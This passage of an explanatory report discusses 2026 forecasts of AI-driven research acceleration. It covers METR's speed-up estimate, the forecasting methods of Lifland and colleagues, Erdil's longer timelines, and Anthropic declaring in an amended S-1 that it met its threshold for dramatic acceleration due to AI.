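METR's assessment appeared less than three months later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that it implies a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which is roughly the speed-up there would be if AI accounts for 80% of the increase in the index's growth rate. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. METR's assessment also put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*, which had been too optimistic about SWE-bench scores the year before.

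A forecaster who gives an outcome 4% should see it happen about one time in 25, so this doesn't prove that the model was wrong. Lifland and colleagues decided that it was. All of them now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. These are the dates their methods give for it:

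| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in research taste (skill at choosing experiments) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | late 2027 |
| Extend the gain in uplift for each point on the benchmark index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Keep only runs of their own model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

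The methods behind these seemingly consistent dates share much of their evidence. Most use data from Anthropic, and the last depends directly on METR's estimate. If the true acceleration was 1.3 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI's contribution would be a speed-up of 1.24, no more than Greenblatt had expected. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible errors in their modelling. They also found that the last method gave later dates when they required the model to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May.

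Others expect a much longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Dwarkesh Patel published in November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65% chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The definitions differ somewhat, but not by enough to explain such a large gap between forecasters who all have access to METR's report.

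### Acting on a forecast

Anthropic has based a safety decision on expected progress. Its safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. According to Cotra's summary, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and when AI is plausibly the cause.

In early November 2026, Anthropic warned in its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, that it might soon meet the threshold. Cotra thought METR's assessment showed that it already had. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had also judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models were past the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low. On November 10, Anthropic declared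 in an amended S-1 that it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

Because the wording is "expects", the company can act before it has a finished network to test. Waiting for a test result could be risky if the next model arrives quickly and helps build the one after it.

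But no one outside Anthropic could score its declaration as a forecast, because it gives no probability or date and doesn't name any task that the future models should be able to do. That is acceptable for a precaution, which can be sensible even when the danger is far from certain.

### Trends and abilities nobody has measured

METR's trend line goes back to 2019, but METR drew it in 2025, after choosing tasks that suited both the weakest and the strongest models. Nobody could have used it in 2020 to predict the arrival of coding agents, and its record as a forecasting tool covers less than two years.

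Second Thoughts gives an older example of the problem. In 2013, someone looking at speech recognition scores could have made a reasonable forecast of those scores for 2015, but could not have used them to predict that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016. Forecasters face the same difficulty with future models because nobody has yet built tests that will be hard enough for those models.

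A trend can also continue while one ability improves faster, as happened with Mythos Preview's exploits, or more slowly. An average over many tasks hides both differences. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, so scores on those tasks may keep rising without much improvement in choosing a research direction or judging an argument. According to Newsroom America, models still did worse than people when METR asked them to score philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

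A forecaster could now start tracking a trend for such tasks, and for some of them the trend may be as steady as the one for coding. Designing useful evaluations would be a hard task to start with, because models score zero on it, which leaves no trend to extrapolate.
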